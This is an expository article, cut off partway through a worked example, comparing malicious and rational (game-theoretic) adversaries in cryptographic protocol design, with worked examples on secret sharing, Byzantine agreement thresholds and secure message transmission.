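# Rational and malicious adversaries in cryptographic protocol design

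## The classical malicious adversary and the game theory used to replace it

A cryptographic protocol is a set of instructions that several parties follow to carry out a joint task when they distrust one another or the network between them. For example, bidders may want to hold a sealed auction without an auctioneer, or a patient may want to check her DNA against a hospital's database without either side showing its data to the other. A security proof for such a protocol has to specify the attacker. Since the 1980s, the standard choice has been a malicious (or Byzantine) adversary, who controls some of the parties or channels and may make them behave in any way, for any purpose. Other definitions draw on game theory and assume a rational adversary, who has the same powers but picks the strategy with the highest expected utility. A protocol designed for a rational adversary has to make harmful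 attacks unprofitable, which can be easier than preventing them.

### What the adversary controls

The adversary in a security proof is a single imagined entity that controls every corrupted party and pools everything they see, so five corrupted servers act as one coordinated attacker. All other parties are honest, meaning that they follow the protocol whatever their incentives. *Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2021) surveys the field in which parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs. It classifies adversaries by what the corrupted parties may do and when they are corrupted.

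A semi-honest adversary makes the parties it controls follow the protocol exactly, but reads everything that passes through them to try to learn something it should not. A malicious adversary may also send false messages, stop responding partway through, or change its plan based on what it has seen. According to Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, some natural protocols that are secure against semi-honest parties break completely if a party merely chooses its random numbers non-randomly.

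A static adversary must choose which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts, while an adaptive adversary can choose them as the protocol runs. If a protocol hands its work to a small, randomly chosen committee, a static adversary controls members only if parties it has already corrupted are selected. An adaptive adversary can wait for the selection and then corrupt the members. In the proactive model, operators can also clean a corrupted machine and make it honest again. *Static vs. Adaptive Security in Perfect MPC* notes that the vast majority of protocols for joint computation are proven secure only against static adversaries.

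The adversary's computing power is either unlimited or restricted to feasible computation, which by convention means a number of steps polynomial in the security parameter (a number the designer can raise, such as the key length). Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, explains that this convention is deliberately uneven, in that a small, fixed polynomial bounds the legitimate users' work while the attacker may use any polynomial, however large.

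The last limit is the corruption threshold, the largest number *t* of the *n* parties that the adversary may control while the guarantee holds. Lindell gives three cases for general joint computation. If *t* < *n*/3, secure protocols exist for every function. If *t* < *n*/2, they still exist, provided that the parties have a broadcast channel, which assures them that they all received the same message from a sender. If *t* ≥ *n*/2, protocols can offer only a weaker guarantee, under which the adversary may obtain the result and keep it from the honest parties. Narrower tasks, such as reaching agreement or sending one message over several wires, have their own thresholds.

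Within these limits, a "worst case" guarantee holds against every strategy, including attacks that bring the attacker nothing, attacks that harm the attacker and attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Katz remarks in *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography* that treating a player as malicious is, to some extent, treating its preferences as completely unknown. The guarantee can still depend on assumptions about people. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025) separates "state-of-the-world" assumptions, such as the hardness of a mathematical problem, from behavioural ones, and an honest majority is a behavioural assumption. Proofs in the malicious model work without an explanation of why the corrupted parties attack, but they often depend on most parties not attacking, for reasons that lie outside the model.

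### The ideal functionality and the simulator

A security definition must also state what has to hold under every strategy, and one way to do this is to list the required properties. For a sealed auction, Lindell's list would require privacy (nobody learns anything about the losing bids beyond what the result implies), correctness (the highest bid wins), independence of inputs (nobody can make a bid depend on another's), guaranteed output delivery (nobody can stop the others from getting the result), and fairness (cheating bidders get the result only if the honest bidders do). Privacy does not guarantee independence, because with some encryption schemes a bidder can turn a rival's encrypted $100 into a valid encrypted $101 without learning the amount. This example also shows why a list makes a poor definition, since it may omit a property that is needed.

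The standard definition compares a real protocol with an ideal world in which an incorruptible trusted party, the ideal functionality, privately receives everyone's input, computes the result and hands each party its output. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, traces the idea to work by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in 1987. In the ideal world, an attacker can only choose the inputs of the parties it controls and read their outputs. A real protocol is secure if any damage an adversary can do to it could also be done by an adversary in the ideal world.

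To prove this, the cryptographer constructs a simulator, an attacker in the ideal world who reproduces everything the real attacker sees and causes. In symbols, a protocol π securely computes a function *f* if for every adversary *A* there is a simulator *S* such that

IDEAL(*f*, *S*) ≈ REAL(π, *A*),

where each side stands for the outputs of the honest parties together with whatever the attacker outputs, and ≈ means that nobody can tell the two apart. Including the attacker's output secures privacy, and including the honest parties' outputs secures correctness.

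Encryption is the simplest case. Suppose an adversary *A* sees a ciphertext and tries to guess something about the message. The simulator, which receives no ciphertext, encrypts a string of zeros, runs *A* on the result, and outputs *A*'s guess. If *A* guessed noticeably better with the real ciphertext, it could be used to distinguish an encryption of the message from an encryption of zeros, which the security of the encryption rules out. So *A* learns nothing from the ciphertext that it could not have worked out without it.

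The comparison also determines what does not count as a breach. If two colleagues use a protocol to find out who earns more, either can enter an absurdly high salary. If they compute their average salary, each can work out the other's from the average and their own. Both would be possible with a trusted party, so no protocol has to prevent them. Where full fairness cannot be achieved, cryptographers weaken the ideal functionality so that it gives the adversary its output first, then lets the adversary decide whether the honest parties get theirs. They call this weaker guarantee security with abort.

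### Levels of security, and a secret split in three

How closely the two worlds must match depends on the level of security. Perfect security allows no difference, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Statistical security allows a negligible difference against the same attacker. Computational security allows a negligible difference only against attackers limited to feasible computation, and it assumes that some problem is hard. Almost all computational security requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but nobody has proved that they exist.

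A quantity is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter κ. For example, 2^(−κ) is negligible, but 1/κ^10 is not. At κ = 10, 2^(−κ) is about one in a thousand and 1/κ^10 is one in ten billion, but from κ = 59 onwards 2^(−κ) is smaller, and it eventually becomes smaller than one over any other power of κ too. Goldreich explains that negligible is defined this way because an event of negligible probability stays rare even if an attacker repeats the attempt as often as it feasibly can.

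Many protocols in this field depend on secret sharing, which achieves perfect secrecy with school algebra. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, started from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir instead used the fact that two points determine a line, three points determine a parabola, and so on.

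Suppose a dealer wants to share the secret 7 among three people so that any two can recover it. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 11, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 10. The dealer draws a random slope from 0 to 10, say 3, and obtains the line *q*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*, whose value at zero is the secret. Person 1 receives *q*(1) = 10, person 2 receives *q*(2) = 13, which wraps to 2, and person 3 receives *q*(3) = 16, which wraps to 5. Together, persons 1 and 3 hold the points (1, 10) and (3, 5). The slope between them is (5 − 10)/(3 − 1) = −5/2, which equals 6/2 = 3 because −5 is the same as 6 modulo 11. Subtracting the slope from *q*(1) gives the secret, *q*(0) = 10 − 3 = 7.

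Person 1 alone has one point, and each possible secret from 0 to 10 corresponds to exactly one line through it. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven secrets are equally likely, and Person 1 can't narrow them down with any amount of computing power. In general, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree *t*, so any *t* + 1 shares are enough to recover the secret, while *t* shares reveal nothing about it.

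That is enough for semi-honest parties. Suppose instead that person 3, after hearing person 1's share, announces 6 instead of 5. Person 1 computes a slope of −4/2 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11, and a secret of 10 − 9 = 1, while person 3 knows that the secret is 7. If person 2 joins in, the group can detect the lie, because no single line passes through (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 6). They still can't tell who lied, since any two of the three points fit some line. A proof of security against malicious adversaries must account for this lie whether or not person 3 has any reason to tell it.

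Parties can also compute on shares. If each party adds its shares of two secrets, the results are shares of the sum. Multiplying shares also works, but it raises the degree of the polynomial from *t* to 2*t*, so the parties need 2*t* + 1 shares to determine the product. With *n* parties, this requires *t* < *n*/2, which is why an honest majority is needed.

### Utility, best responses and equilibrium

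In game theory, each player has a utility function that assigns higher numbers to outcomes the player prefers. When the outcome depends on chance, the player's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. Katz illustrates the basic notions with a two-player game in which each player chooses between two actions, called "yield" and "insist" here. The first number in each cell is player 1's utility, and the second is player 2's.

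| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1 insists** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response is a strategy that gives the highest expected utility available, given the other players' strategies. If player 2 yields with probability *p*, player 1 expects 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from yielding and 3*p* from insisting, so insisting is the best response when *p* is above one half, and yielding is when *p* is below it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Formally, no player *i* has an alternative strategy σ′ᵢ for which *u*ᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) > *u*ᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ), where σ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies. This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player yields and the other insists. In the third, each player tosses a fair coin to decide and has an expected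 utility of 1.5. Each would get 2 if both yielded, but that is not an equilibrium because either player could gain 1 by insisting instead.

The definition allows ties, so a player who does equally well by following a protocol and by wrecking it may do either, and designers who rely on incentives have to watch for such cases. It also covers deviations by only one player at a time, while cryptographers tend to consider coalitions under a single command. Katz points out two further weaknesses. The theory usually treats everyone's utilities as common knowledge, which is a strong assumption, and it assumes that players care only about average payoffs and not about risk, which is generally unrealistic.

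Researchers have brought these notions into protocol design in two ways. Some assume that honest parties follow the protocol and give a utility function only to the adversary. Only the adversary then has a choice to make, so the analysis consists of finding its best response. Others treat every participant as rational, so the protocol itself has to be an equilibrium.

The "security games" of ordinary cryptographic definitions are different from both. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026), an introduction to electronic voting, describes a typical one. The adversary names two messages, a challenger picks one by a coin toss, encrypts it and returns the ciphertext, and the adversary wins if it guesses which message was encrypted. The scheme is secure if every adversary wins with probability at most one half plus a negligible amount. This is a probability experiment with no utilities,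 so the concept of an equilibrium doesn't apply. The challenger follows a fixed script, "winning" is a label for the event whose probability is bounded, and the bound covers every adversary, whether or not it wants to win.

### The complaint against the worst case, and the reply

The case for rational adversaries begins with the limits on what protocols can achieve against malicious ones. In *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority*, Ong, Parkes and colleagues cite Cleve's theorem that two parties who exchange messages in turn cannot toss a coin fairly, even with computational security. The result extends to any number of parties, because one can divide them into two halves and treat each half as a single player. A designer who wants security against malicious adversaries must therefore assume that most participants are honest or accept that some may not receive their output.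 Malicious adversaries also reduce the number of corrupted parties a protocol can tolerate. With perfect security and private channels, parties can compute any function when fewer than half of them are corrupted, if those parties are semi-honest, but the limit falls to fewer than a third if they are malicious.

These restrictions apply even when the attacks would not benefit the attacker. A participant who needs the result as much as everyone else, or who would lose a deposit or a customer by cheating, may not behave like the adversary in Cleve's theorem. Ong and colleagues suggest that rational deviations may be easier to handle than malicious ones, and that protocols could have better properties as a result. The argument that divides the parties into two halves is also weaker, since a rational party joins a coordinated attack only if it stands to gain from it.

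The classical reply predates most of this work. Goldreich gave it in the preface to *Foundations of Cryptography* (2001) and repeated it almost word for word in the 2019 survey. He argues that the adversary acts after the designer has finished and will look for precisely the situations the designer considered untypical. Hence "it makes little sense to make assumptions regarding the specific strategy" of an attacker, and the only defensible assumptions concern its computing power. A utility function describes the attacker's preferences and leaves it free to choose any strategy that serves them, but the designer still uses the function to disregard strategies that do not. If the attacker wants something else, such as to ruin a competitor even at a loss to itself, those strategies become threats again. The classical guarantee avoids this risk because it assumes nothing about motives.

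The reply is strong for corrupted parties, but it does not cover parties the proof assumes are honest. Katz calls the cryptographic and game-theoretic viewpoints incomparable for this reason. A protocol for rational players need not withstand irrational behaviour, but it cannot rely on anyone to follow the rules against their own interest. The difference matters in practice for blockchains, which are shared ledgers maintained by participants who earn rewards for the work. Psomas and colleagues argue that an honest majority does not by itself make such a protocol stable against self-interested participants. They cite a long series of papers on how participants can profit by departing from the protocol to manipulate timestamps, their own rewards and even the value of the currency.

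## Defining security by an attacker's preferences: Byzantine agreement

In Byzantine agreement, several parties must agree on one value even though some may work against the rest. Lamport, Shostak and Pease named the problem in 1982 with a story about the generals of a Byzantine army, who have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors, and the loyal ones must all attack or all retreat. The task involves no secrets and has few possible outcomes, so it is a convenient first case for comparing a definition of security that covers every attack with one that depends on what the attacker wants.

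### Consensus, broadcast and their classical thresholds

The problem has two versions. In consensus, each of the *n* parties starts with an input, which in the simplest case is a single bit. A secure protocol has two properties:

- Consistency: all honest parties output the same value *w*.
- Correctness: if all honest parties start with the same input *v*, then *w* = *v*.

In broadcast, only one party, the sender, has an input. Consistency is the same as before, and correctness means that if the sender is honest, every honest party outputs the sender's input. If the honest parties start consensus with different inputs, or if the sender in a broadcast is corrupted, the definitions allow any output, as long as all honest parties share it.

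*Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement* (Katz, 2021) gives the classical thresholds for a synchronous network, where messages arrive within a known time and each pair of parties has a channel on which nobody else can forge messages. Without further setup, broadcast and consensus are both possible exactly when *t* < *n*/3. If the parties also have a public-key infrastructure, meaning that they all hold the same list of everyone's keys for checking digital signatures, broadcast is possible for any *t* < *n*. Consensus is then possible for *t* < *n*/2, because each party can broadcast its input and all can take the majority. Signatures don't help with perfect security, because an adversary always has a tiny chance of guessing a signing key.

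The standard broadcast protocol with signatures comes from Dolev and Strong. The sender signs its value and sends it to everyone. In each later round, a party that receives a new value adds its signature and passes it on. It accepts a value that arrives in round *i* only if at least *i* different parties, including the sender, have signed it. After *t* + 1 rounds, each party outputs the value it accepted, or a default if it accepted none or more than one. A corrupted sender can sign both 0 and 1, but it can't make just one honest party accept the second value in the last round. A value accepted in round *t* + 1 carries *t* + 1 signatures, so at least one honest party has signed it earlier and passed it to everyone. Dolev and Strong also proved that no deterministic protocol can achieve broadcast in fewer rounds, according to Yamashita and Yasunaga's *Rational Broadcast Protocols against Timid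 Adversaries*.

Broadcast can tolerate a corrupted majority, yet blockchains are vulnerable to a "51% attack". In *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right*, Sridhar, Tas and colleagues trace the difference to clients, who read a ledger without helping to run it. A ledger can tolerate a corrupted majority if its clients are online from the start and pass messages on. If clients join late or only listen, no protocol can keep the ledger both consistent and growing once half of the parties running it are corrupted.

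Consensus is impossible if half or more of the *n* parties can be corrupted, even with signatures or a broadcast channel. Suppose that the first half of the parties have input 0, the second half have input 1, and everybody follows the protocol. If the adversary controls the first half, all honest inputs are 1, so the second half must output 1. If the adversary controls the second half, the first half must output 0. If it controls nobody, the two halves must output the same value. The messages are identical in all three cases, so the honest parties can't tell which case they are in, and no protocol can meet all three requirements. The corrupted parties in this proof follow the protocol and do harm only by taking part with the "wrong" input.

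### An adversary with three payoffs

Groce, Katz and colleagues (2012), in *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, asked what happens to these limits if the adversary has preferences. Their model gives a utility function only to the adversary, which is static, has unlimited computing power and controls up to *t* parties. The adversary also knows the honest parties' inputs, an assumption that makes security harder to achieve. Its utility depends only on what the honest parties output:

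- *u*₀ if they all output 0,
- *u*₁ if they all output 1,
- *u*₂ if they disagree.

With only one player, an equilibrium is a strategy with the highest expected utility. The three numbers are a considerable simplification, because they don't distinguish a single dissenting general from an even split, or include whatever the adversary might lose if the others caught it.

The classical and rational definitions of perfect security now differ as follows.

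*Classical:* for all inputs of the honest parties and **every** strategy of the adversary, consistency and correctness hold.

*Rational:* for all inputs of the honest parties, the adversary has **some** strategy *S* such that

1. *S* is harmless, meaning that consistency and correctness hold with certainty when the adversary plays *S*, and
2. *S* is a best response, meaning that *U*(*S*) ≥ *U*(*S*′) for every other strategy *S*′, where *U* is the expected utility.

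Yamashita and Yasunaga use a definition of the same form for attackers who dislike detection, and build a broadcast protocol against them that takes only five rounds. Both definitions allow harmful strategies to exist, as long as none gives the attacker more utility than *S*.

The "≥" in the second condition allows ties. In the simplest broadcast protocol, the sender sends its bit to everyone and each party outputs what it receives. A corrupted sender can cause disagreement by sending 0 to some parties and 1 to others. If *u*₀ = *u*₁ = *u*₂, the adversary has no preference between doing this and sending everyone the same bit. Sending the same bit is therefore a best response, and the protocol counts as secure. Groce and colleagues assume that the three utilities are distinct, but add that their proofs also work if some are equal. The proofs do hold in that case, but with equal utilities the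 guarantee depends on the adversary choosing the harmless option when it has no reason to prefer it.

Strategies can tie even when the utilities are distinct, because the adversary compares averages. If *u*₀ = 0, *u*₁ = 1 and *u*₂ = 2, certain agreement on 1 gives an average utility of 1, and so does an attack that leads to disagreement half the time and to agreement on 0 otherwise. A stricter definition would require every best response to be harmless. A cautious designer might also require every harmful strategy to leave the adversary worse off by some minimum amount, in case the estimates of its utilities are slightly off.

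A similar problem arises when many participants each have their own preferences. Srivastava and Gujar (2024), in *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority*, describe a protocol in which following the rules is an equilibrium, but the rational participants prefer a second equilibrium that causes disagreement. Proving that following the rules is an equilibrium therefore doesn't show that participants will follow them.

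### Does classical security imply rational security?

Groce and colleagues state that a protocol with perfect classical security is also secure against a rational adversary with any utilities. They base this on the observation that every adversary strategy is a best response to such a protocol, an observation Gopal (2023) repeats in *Topics in Advanced Cryptography*. The theorem is right, but the observation is too strong. In a secure broadcast with a corrupted sender, the honest parties will agree, but the sender can still choose the bit they agree on. If *u*₁ > *u*₀, a sender who broadcasts 0 gets less utility than it could, so broadcasting 0 is not a best response.

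The theorem needs a slightly different argument. Classical security means that every strategy is harmless, so any best response is harmless too. The proof must then show that a best response exists.

In broadcast, if the sender is honest, the honest parties output its bit whatever the adversary does, so every strategy gives the adversary the same utility. If the sender is corrupted, the adversary can follow the protocol with its preferred bit as the input. The honest parties can't distinguish this from a run with an honest sender, so they output that bit. Since disagreement is impossible, no other strategy gives the adversary higher utility.

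For consensus, the result is again fixed if all honest parties have the same input. If their inputs differ, the adversary may influence which bit they agree on. If the protocol has a fixed number of rounds and messages of limited length, the adversary has only finitely many deterministic strategies, so one of them must give it at least as much utility as any other. The utility of a randomised strategy is an average of the utilities of deterministic ones, so it can't be higher than the best of them. This completes the proof. The protocol also meets the stricter definition, because there are no harmful strategies that could tie with the best harmless one.

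By the same reasoning, statistical security allows a best response to do harm with negligible probability, as Gopal's definition of statistical security against rational adversaries permits. Groce and colleagues instead require a strategy that never does harm but may fall short of the best response by a negligible amount.

The argument is shorter in Yamashita and Yasunaga's model, where the adversary doesn't care which value the honest parties agree on. Against a classically secure protocol, it can achieve nothing better than remaining undetected, which a harmless adversary also achieves.

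All of this assumes that honest parties follow the protocol regardless of their own interests. *A Theory of BAR Games*, by Clement, Napper and colleagues, drops that assumption and models reliable broadcast as a game in which nodes are selfish and some may be Byzantine. The Dolev–Strong protocol, which is secure against any number of malicious parties, fails in that game.

The converse of the theorem is false, and the simplest broadcast protocol is a counterexample. With at least three parties, a corrupted sender can make two others disagree, so the protocol is not classically secure for even one corruption. But if disagreement is the adversary's worst outcome, a corrupted sender does best to send its preferred bit to everyone, and any common output is acceptable when the sender is corrupted. If the sender is honest, everyone receives the right bit. So this one-round protocol is secure against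 such a rational adversary for any *t* < *n*, without signatures.

### Consensus with a corrupted majority

Groce and colleagues also get past the *n*/2 limit for consensus. Suppose that *u*₂ > *u*₁ > *u*₀, so the adversary would most like disagreement and would least like agreement on 0. Suppose also that the parties have a broadcast channel that is secure in the classical sense. The protocol has two steps:

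1. Every party broadcasts its input.
2. If all the values match, each party outputs that value. Otherwise, each party outputs 0.

Everyone sees the same broadcasts, so the honest parties can't disagree. If any honest party has input 0, the output is 0 whatever the corrupted parties broadcast, which satisfies correctness. If all honest parties have input 1, the adversary can break correctness by broadcasting a single 0, which makes everyone output 0. But this gives the adversary *u*₀, its worst outcome, while broadcasting 1 from every corrupted party gives it *u*₁. The adversary therefore strictly prefers to broadcast 1, so the protocol is secure for any *t* < *n*, even under the stricter definition.

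The classical impossibility proof still applies to this protocol. When half of the parties broadcast 0 and half broadcast 1, everyone outputs 0. If the adversary controls the half with input 0, the honest parties all have input 1 and output the wrong value, as the proof predicts. The rational definition tolerates this possibility because the adversary does better by broadcasting 1 instead. Corrupted parties therefore do not always avoid harm by following the protocol with their actual inputs. Here, those with input 0 have to broadcast 1.

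The protocol also needs only part of the assumed ranking. The broadcast channel rules out disagreement, so the value of *u*₂ has no effect, and the proof uses only *u*₁ > *u*₀.

The broadcast channel is a strong assumption when most parties may be corrupted, and Groce and colleagues show how to do without it. They prove that if the designer knows all three utilities, both consensus and broadcast are possible with perfect security for any *t* < *n*. Their consensus protocol depends on the adversary's favourite outcome, where *b* denotes the bit that the adversary likes less.

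If the adversary most prefers agreement on the other bit, one round of ordinary messages is enough. Each party sends its input to all the others, then outputs the common value if all the values match and *b* otherwise. If all honest parties hold the adversary's favourite bit, the adversary gets its preferred outcome by following the protocol. If any honest party holds *b*, every honest party sees a *b* and outputs *b*, whatever the adversary sends.

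This protocol fails if the adversary's favourite outcome is disagreement. When the honest parties all hold the bit other than *b*, a corrupted party can send a matching value to some of them and *b* to the rest. Groce and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary messages with detectable broadcast, a tool developed by Fitzi and colleagues that works for any *t* < *n* without prior setup. Except with negligible probability, it either works as a proper broadcast or makes all honest parties abort together. The parties output *b* if there is an abort or a mismatch, so the adversary can always force an abort but gets its worst outcome by doing so. Each detectable broadcast takes *t* + 5 rounds and on the order of *n*⁸(log *n* + *k*)³ bits, where *k* is the security parameter, which is far more time and communication than one round of ordinary messages.

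The classical construction then gives a broadcast protocol, in which the sender sends its input to everyone and the parties run consensus on what they received. The classical construction of consensus from broadcast does not carry over to rational adversaries.

### What a mistaken preference order costs

The protocol with a default of 0 depends on the adversary preferring agreement on 1. Suppose five parties run it and one is corrupted. The table gives the adversary's payoff for the assumed utilities (*u*₀ = 0, *u*₁ = 1, *u*₂ = 2) and with *u*₀ and *u*₁ swapped.

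| Inputs of the four honest parties | Corrupted party broadcasts | Common output | Correctness | Payoff as assumed | Payoff if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 1 | 1 | 1 | holds | 1 | 0 |
| all 1 | 0 | 0 | broken | 0 | 1 |
| all 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | holds | 0 | 1 |
| mixed | 0 or 1 | 0 | holds | 0 | 1 |

When the four honest parties all hold 1, the swapped adversary's best response is to broadcast 0. The honest parties then output a value that none of them started with, and the outcome intended to punish the adversary rewards it instead. The same failure occurs with one corrupted party among a thousand, although the protocol was supposed to tolerate 999. Taking the majority of the broadcasts would have given the right answer against either adversary, as it would against any attacker that controls fewer than half of the parties.

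The size of the mistake doesn't matter, because an adversary that even slightly prefers agreement on 0 will attack every time the honest parties all hold 1. A wrong estimate of *u*₂, however, does not weaken this protocol's security. A designer therefore needs to know which comparisons between outcomes a proof uses, and these may be fewer than the stated assumptions. Otomo and Yasunaga (2025), in *Revisiting Rational Broadcast Protocols*, found that this was the case for the five-round broadcast protocol, which is also secure against some attackers who don't mind being detected.

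Changing the default to 1 would make the protocol secure against the swapped adversary but insecure against the original one. The choice of default depends only on the traitors' preferences, however much a wrong decision would harm the loyal side. Groce and colleagues imagine traitors who most want the loyal generals to disagree and, failing that, want them to retreat. Against such traitors, the default has to be to attack, so the loyal generals must attack whenever the messages don't match, including when they themselves have different opinions. Defaulting to retreat would give the traitors a reason to create doubt, even though a commander might well think it the safer choice.

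The protocol can also fail because of an ordinary crash. If one machine crashes before it broadcasts, the values can't all match, and the others output 0 even if they all hold 1. The threat of a bad outcome doesn't prevent accidental crashes, because nobody chooses them.

### Knowing only whether the adversary wants disagreement

A designer may know whether the adversary wants disagreement without knowing which bit it prefers. The protocol must then be secure against both an adversary that prefers 0 and one that prefers 1. This requirement alone restores the *n*/2 limit for consensus.

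To see why, return to the run in which the first half of the parties have input 0, the second half have input 1, and everyone follows the protocol. The parties must agree when nobody is corrupted, so let *q* be the probability that they agree on 0. Suppose the adversary controls the first half and prefers 0. The honest parties all have input 1, so a harmless strategy must lead to agreement on 1 and earns *u*₁. Following the protocol with input 0 earns *q* · *u*₀ + (1 − *q*) · *u*₁. Since *u*₀ > *u*₁, this is more than *u*₁ unless *q* = 0. If the adversary instead controls the second half and prefers 1, the same calculation requires *q* = 1, so no protocol can satisfy both conditions.

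A designer who knows the adversary's preference has to satisfy only one of them. The protocol in which everyone outputs 0 after a mismatch has *q* = 1, which is the right choice against an adversary that prefers 1.

For an adversary whose worst outcome is disagreement, Groce and colleagues prove that consensus is possible if and only if *t* < *n*/2. In one protocol that achieves this bound, each party sends its input to all the others and outputs the majority value, with a fixed rule for ties. If the honest parties all hold the same bit, that bit wins because they outnumber the corrupted parties. If they hold different bits, the adversary might be able to cause disagreement by sending different messages to different parties, but it does at least as well by sending its preferred bit to everyone. Either that bit wins, which is the adversary's favourite outcome, or too few honest parties hold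 it for anything the adversary sends to change the result.

Broadcast is easier against the same adversary, because a protocol in which the sender sends its bit to everyone works for any *t* < *n*. Against a malicious adversary, the two tasks have the same threshold for perfect security, so this gap appears only when the designer knows something about the adversary's preferences.

Knowing only that the adversary most prefers disagreement does not help the designer. Groce and colleagues report that the classical impossibility proofs all apply and that the thresholds are the same as for a malicious adversary. One can check this for the *n*/3 limit by adding utilities to the proof in Katz's note, which concerns a broadcast with one sender, two receivers and one corruption.

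We connect four programs in a ring: the sender with input 0, receiver A, receiver B, and a second copy of the sender with input 1, which connects back to the first. Each program exchanges messages with two neighbours, just as it would in a real run with three parties. An adversary that corrupts one party can imitate the rest of the ring, so the honest parties can't tell a real run from the ring.

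- Suppose that the adversary corrupts B while the honest sender has input 0. If agreement on 0 is the adversary's worst outcome, it gains from any other result, so the protocol is secure only if A outputs 0 with certainty.
- Suppose that the adversary corrupts A while the honest sender has input 1. If agreement on 1 is its worst outcome, the protocol is secure only if B outputs 1 with certainty.
- Suppose that the adversary corrupts the sender and runs both copies itself. A then outputs 0 and B outputs 1, which is the disagreement the adversary wanted most.

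A protocol that is secure in the first two cases therefore fails in the third. The argument depends on considering both an adversary that dislikes 0 most and one that dislikes 1 most, since one of the first two steps would fail if the designer could rule out either. As in the classical case, the proof also assumes that the adversary can imitate honest parties, which signatures prevent except with small probability.

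The table lists the thresholds. The two rows for a known preference about disagreement are for the case where the designer doesn't know which bit the adversary prefers.

| What the designer knows about the adversary | Consensus | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, no signatures | *t* < *n*/3 | *t* < *n*/3 |
| Nothing, signatures (not perfect security) | *t* < *n*/2 | *t* < *n* |
| Disagreement is its favourite outcome | same as knowing nothing | same as knowing nothing |
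| Disagreement is its worst outcome | *t* < *n*/2 | *t* < *n* |
| All three utilities | *t* < *n* | *t* < *n* |

### From statistical to perfect security

The last row of the table holds for perfect security, although detectable broadcast has a small chance of error. In the classical setting, raising the security parameter reduces this chance but never eliminates it. Against a rational adversary, a small chance of success matters only if it makes the attack worth attempting.

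Suppose again that *u*₂ > *u*₁ > *u*₀ and that the honest parties all hold 1, so the harmless strategy earns *u*₁. An attack on the detectable broadcast succeeds with probability ε and causes disagreement. If it fails, the parties notice, abort and output 0. The attack is worth ε · *u*₂ + (1 − ε) · *u*₀, which is no more than *u*₁ as long as

ε ≤ (*u*₁ − *u*₀) / (*u*₂ − *u*₀).

With *u*₀ = 0, *u*₁ = 1 and *u*₂ = 1,000, the adversary has no reason to attack if the chance of success is at most one in a thousand. If ε = 2^(−*k*), then *k* = 10 is enough, and *k* = 20 is enough if disagreement is worth a million. The designer can therefore fix *k* so that the adversary's best response in this case is certain to be harmless. Groce and colleagues use this idea to argue that, when the designer knows the utilities, a statistically secure protocol exists if and only if a perfectly secure one does.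 This security is "perfect" in an unusual sense, because an attack could still succeed but the adversary has no reason to try it.

The calculation works only if a failed attack leaves the adversary worse off than not attacking. If failure goes unnoticed, or if the harmless strategy already gives the adversary its worst outcome, then any chance of success is worth taking, however large *k* is. This can happen in the detectable-broadcast protocol when the honest parties start with different inputs. They then output *b* even if the adversary doesn't attack, so the threat of outputting *b* no longer deters it. For such inputs, perfect security requires that the adversary have zero probability of causing disagreement, which increasing *k* can't achieve.

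The equivalence also fails when the designer has signatures but doesn't know which bit the adversary prefers. If the adversary most prefers disagreement, signatures raise the threshold for statistical security above *n*/3 but not the threshold for perfect security. Without knowing the utilities, the designer can't choose a *k* that is certain to be large enough, and no default output would punish both an adversary that prefers 0 and one that prefers 1.

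## Privacy, reliability and fear of detection: secure message transmission

Secure message transmission adds two concerns that are absent from Groce and colleagues' model of Byzantine agreement: the message must stay secret, and the attacker has a reason to avoid detection. A sender wants to send a message to a receiver over *n* separate channels, such as network routes that have no machine in common. An attacker controls *t* of the channels and can read, change or block anything sent over them. It has unlimited computing power, and the sender and receiver share no secret key. Their only advantage is that the attacker doesn't control some of the channels, but they don't know which ones.

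Perfect security has two parts here:

- Privacy: what the attacker sees has the same probability distribution whatever the message is.
- Reliability: the receiver always outputs the message that the sender sent.

### The classical limits

Dolev, Dwork, Waarts and Yung introduced the problem in 1993 in *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission*. Spini and Zémor (2016), in *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission in Two Rounds*, restate the 1993 paper's limits for a malicious attacker. With a single round, in which only the sender transmits, perfect security is possible exactly when *t* < *n*/3. With two or more rounds, the receiver can also transmit, and perfect security is possible exactly when *t* < *n*/2. Fujita, Koshiba and Yasunaga (2021), in *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission against Rational Adversaries*, give the same limits in their introduction but swap them in Theorem 1.

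An example with three channels, one of them corrupted, shows why a single round fails at *t* = *n*/3. Suppose the sender transmits (*a*, *b*, *c*) for the message *m*. Channel 1 alone must reveal nothing, so some transmission (*a*, *b*′, *c*′) with the same first part must be possible for another message *m*′. If the receiver gets (*a*, *b*, *c*′), either the sender sent *m* and the attacker changed channel 3, or the sender sent *m*′ and the attacker changed channel 2. The receiver can't tell which, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

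With two rounds, the receiver can first send random numbers, and the sender can then report how they arrived. Spini and Zémor's protocol works this way. Here is a small version with three channels and arithmetic modulo 11, as in the earlier example of secret sharing.

1. The receiver draws two random lines and sends their values at 1, 2 and 3 over channels 1, 2 and 3. The line 7 + 3*x* gives (10, 2, 5), and the line 4 + *x* gives (5, 6, 7). The attacker controls channel 3 and adds 1 to the first line's value and 2 to the second's, so the sender gets (10, 2, 6) and (5, 6, 9).
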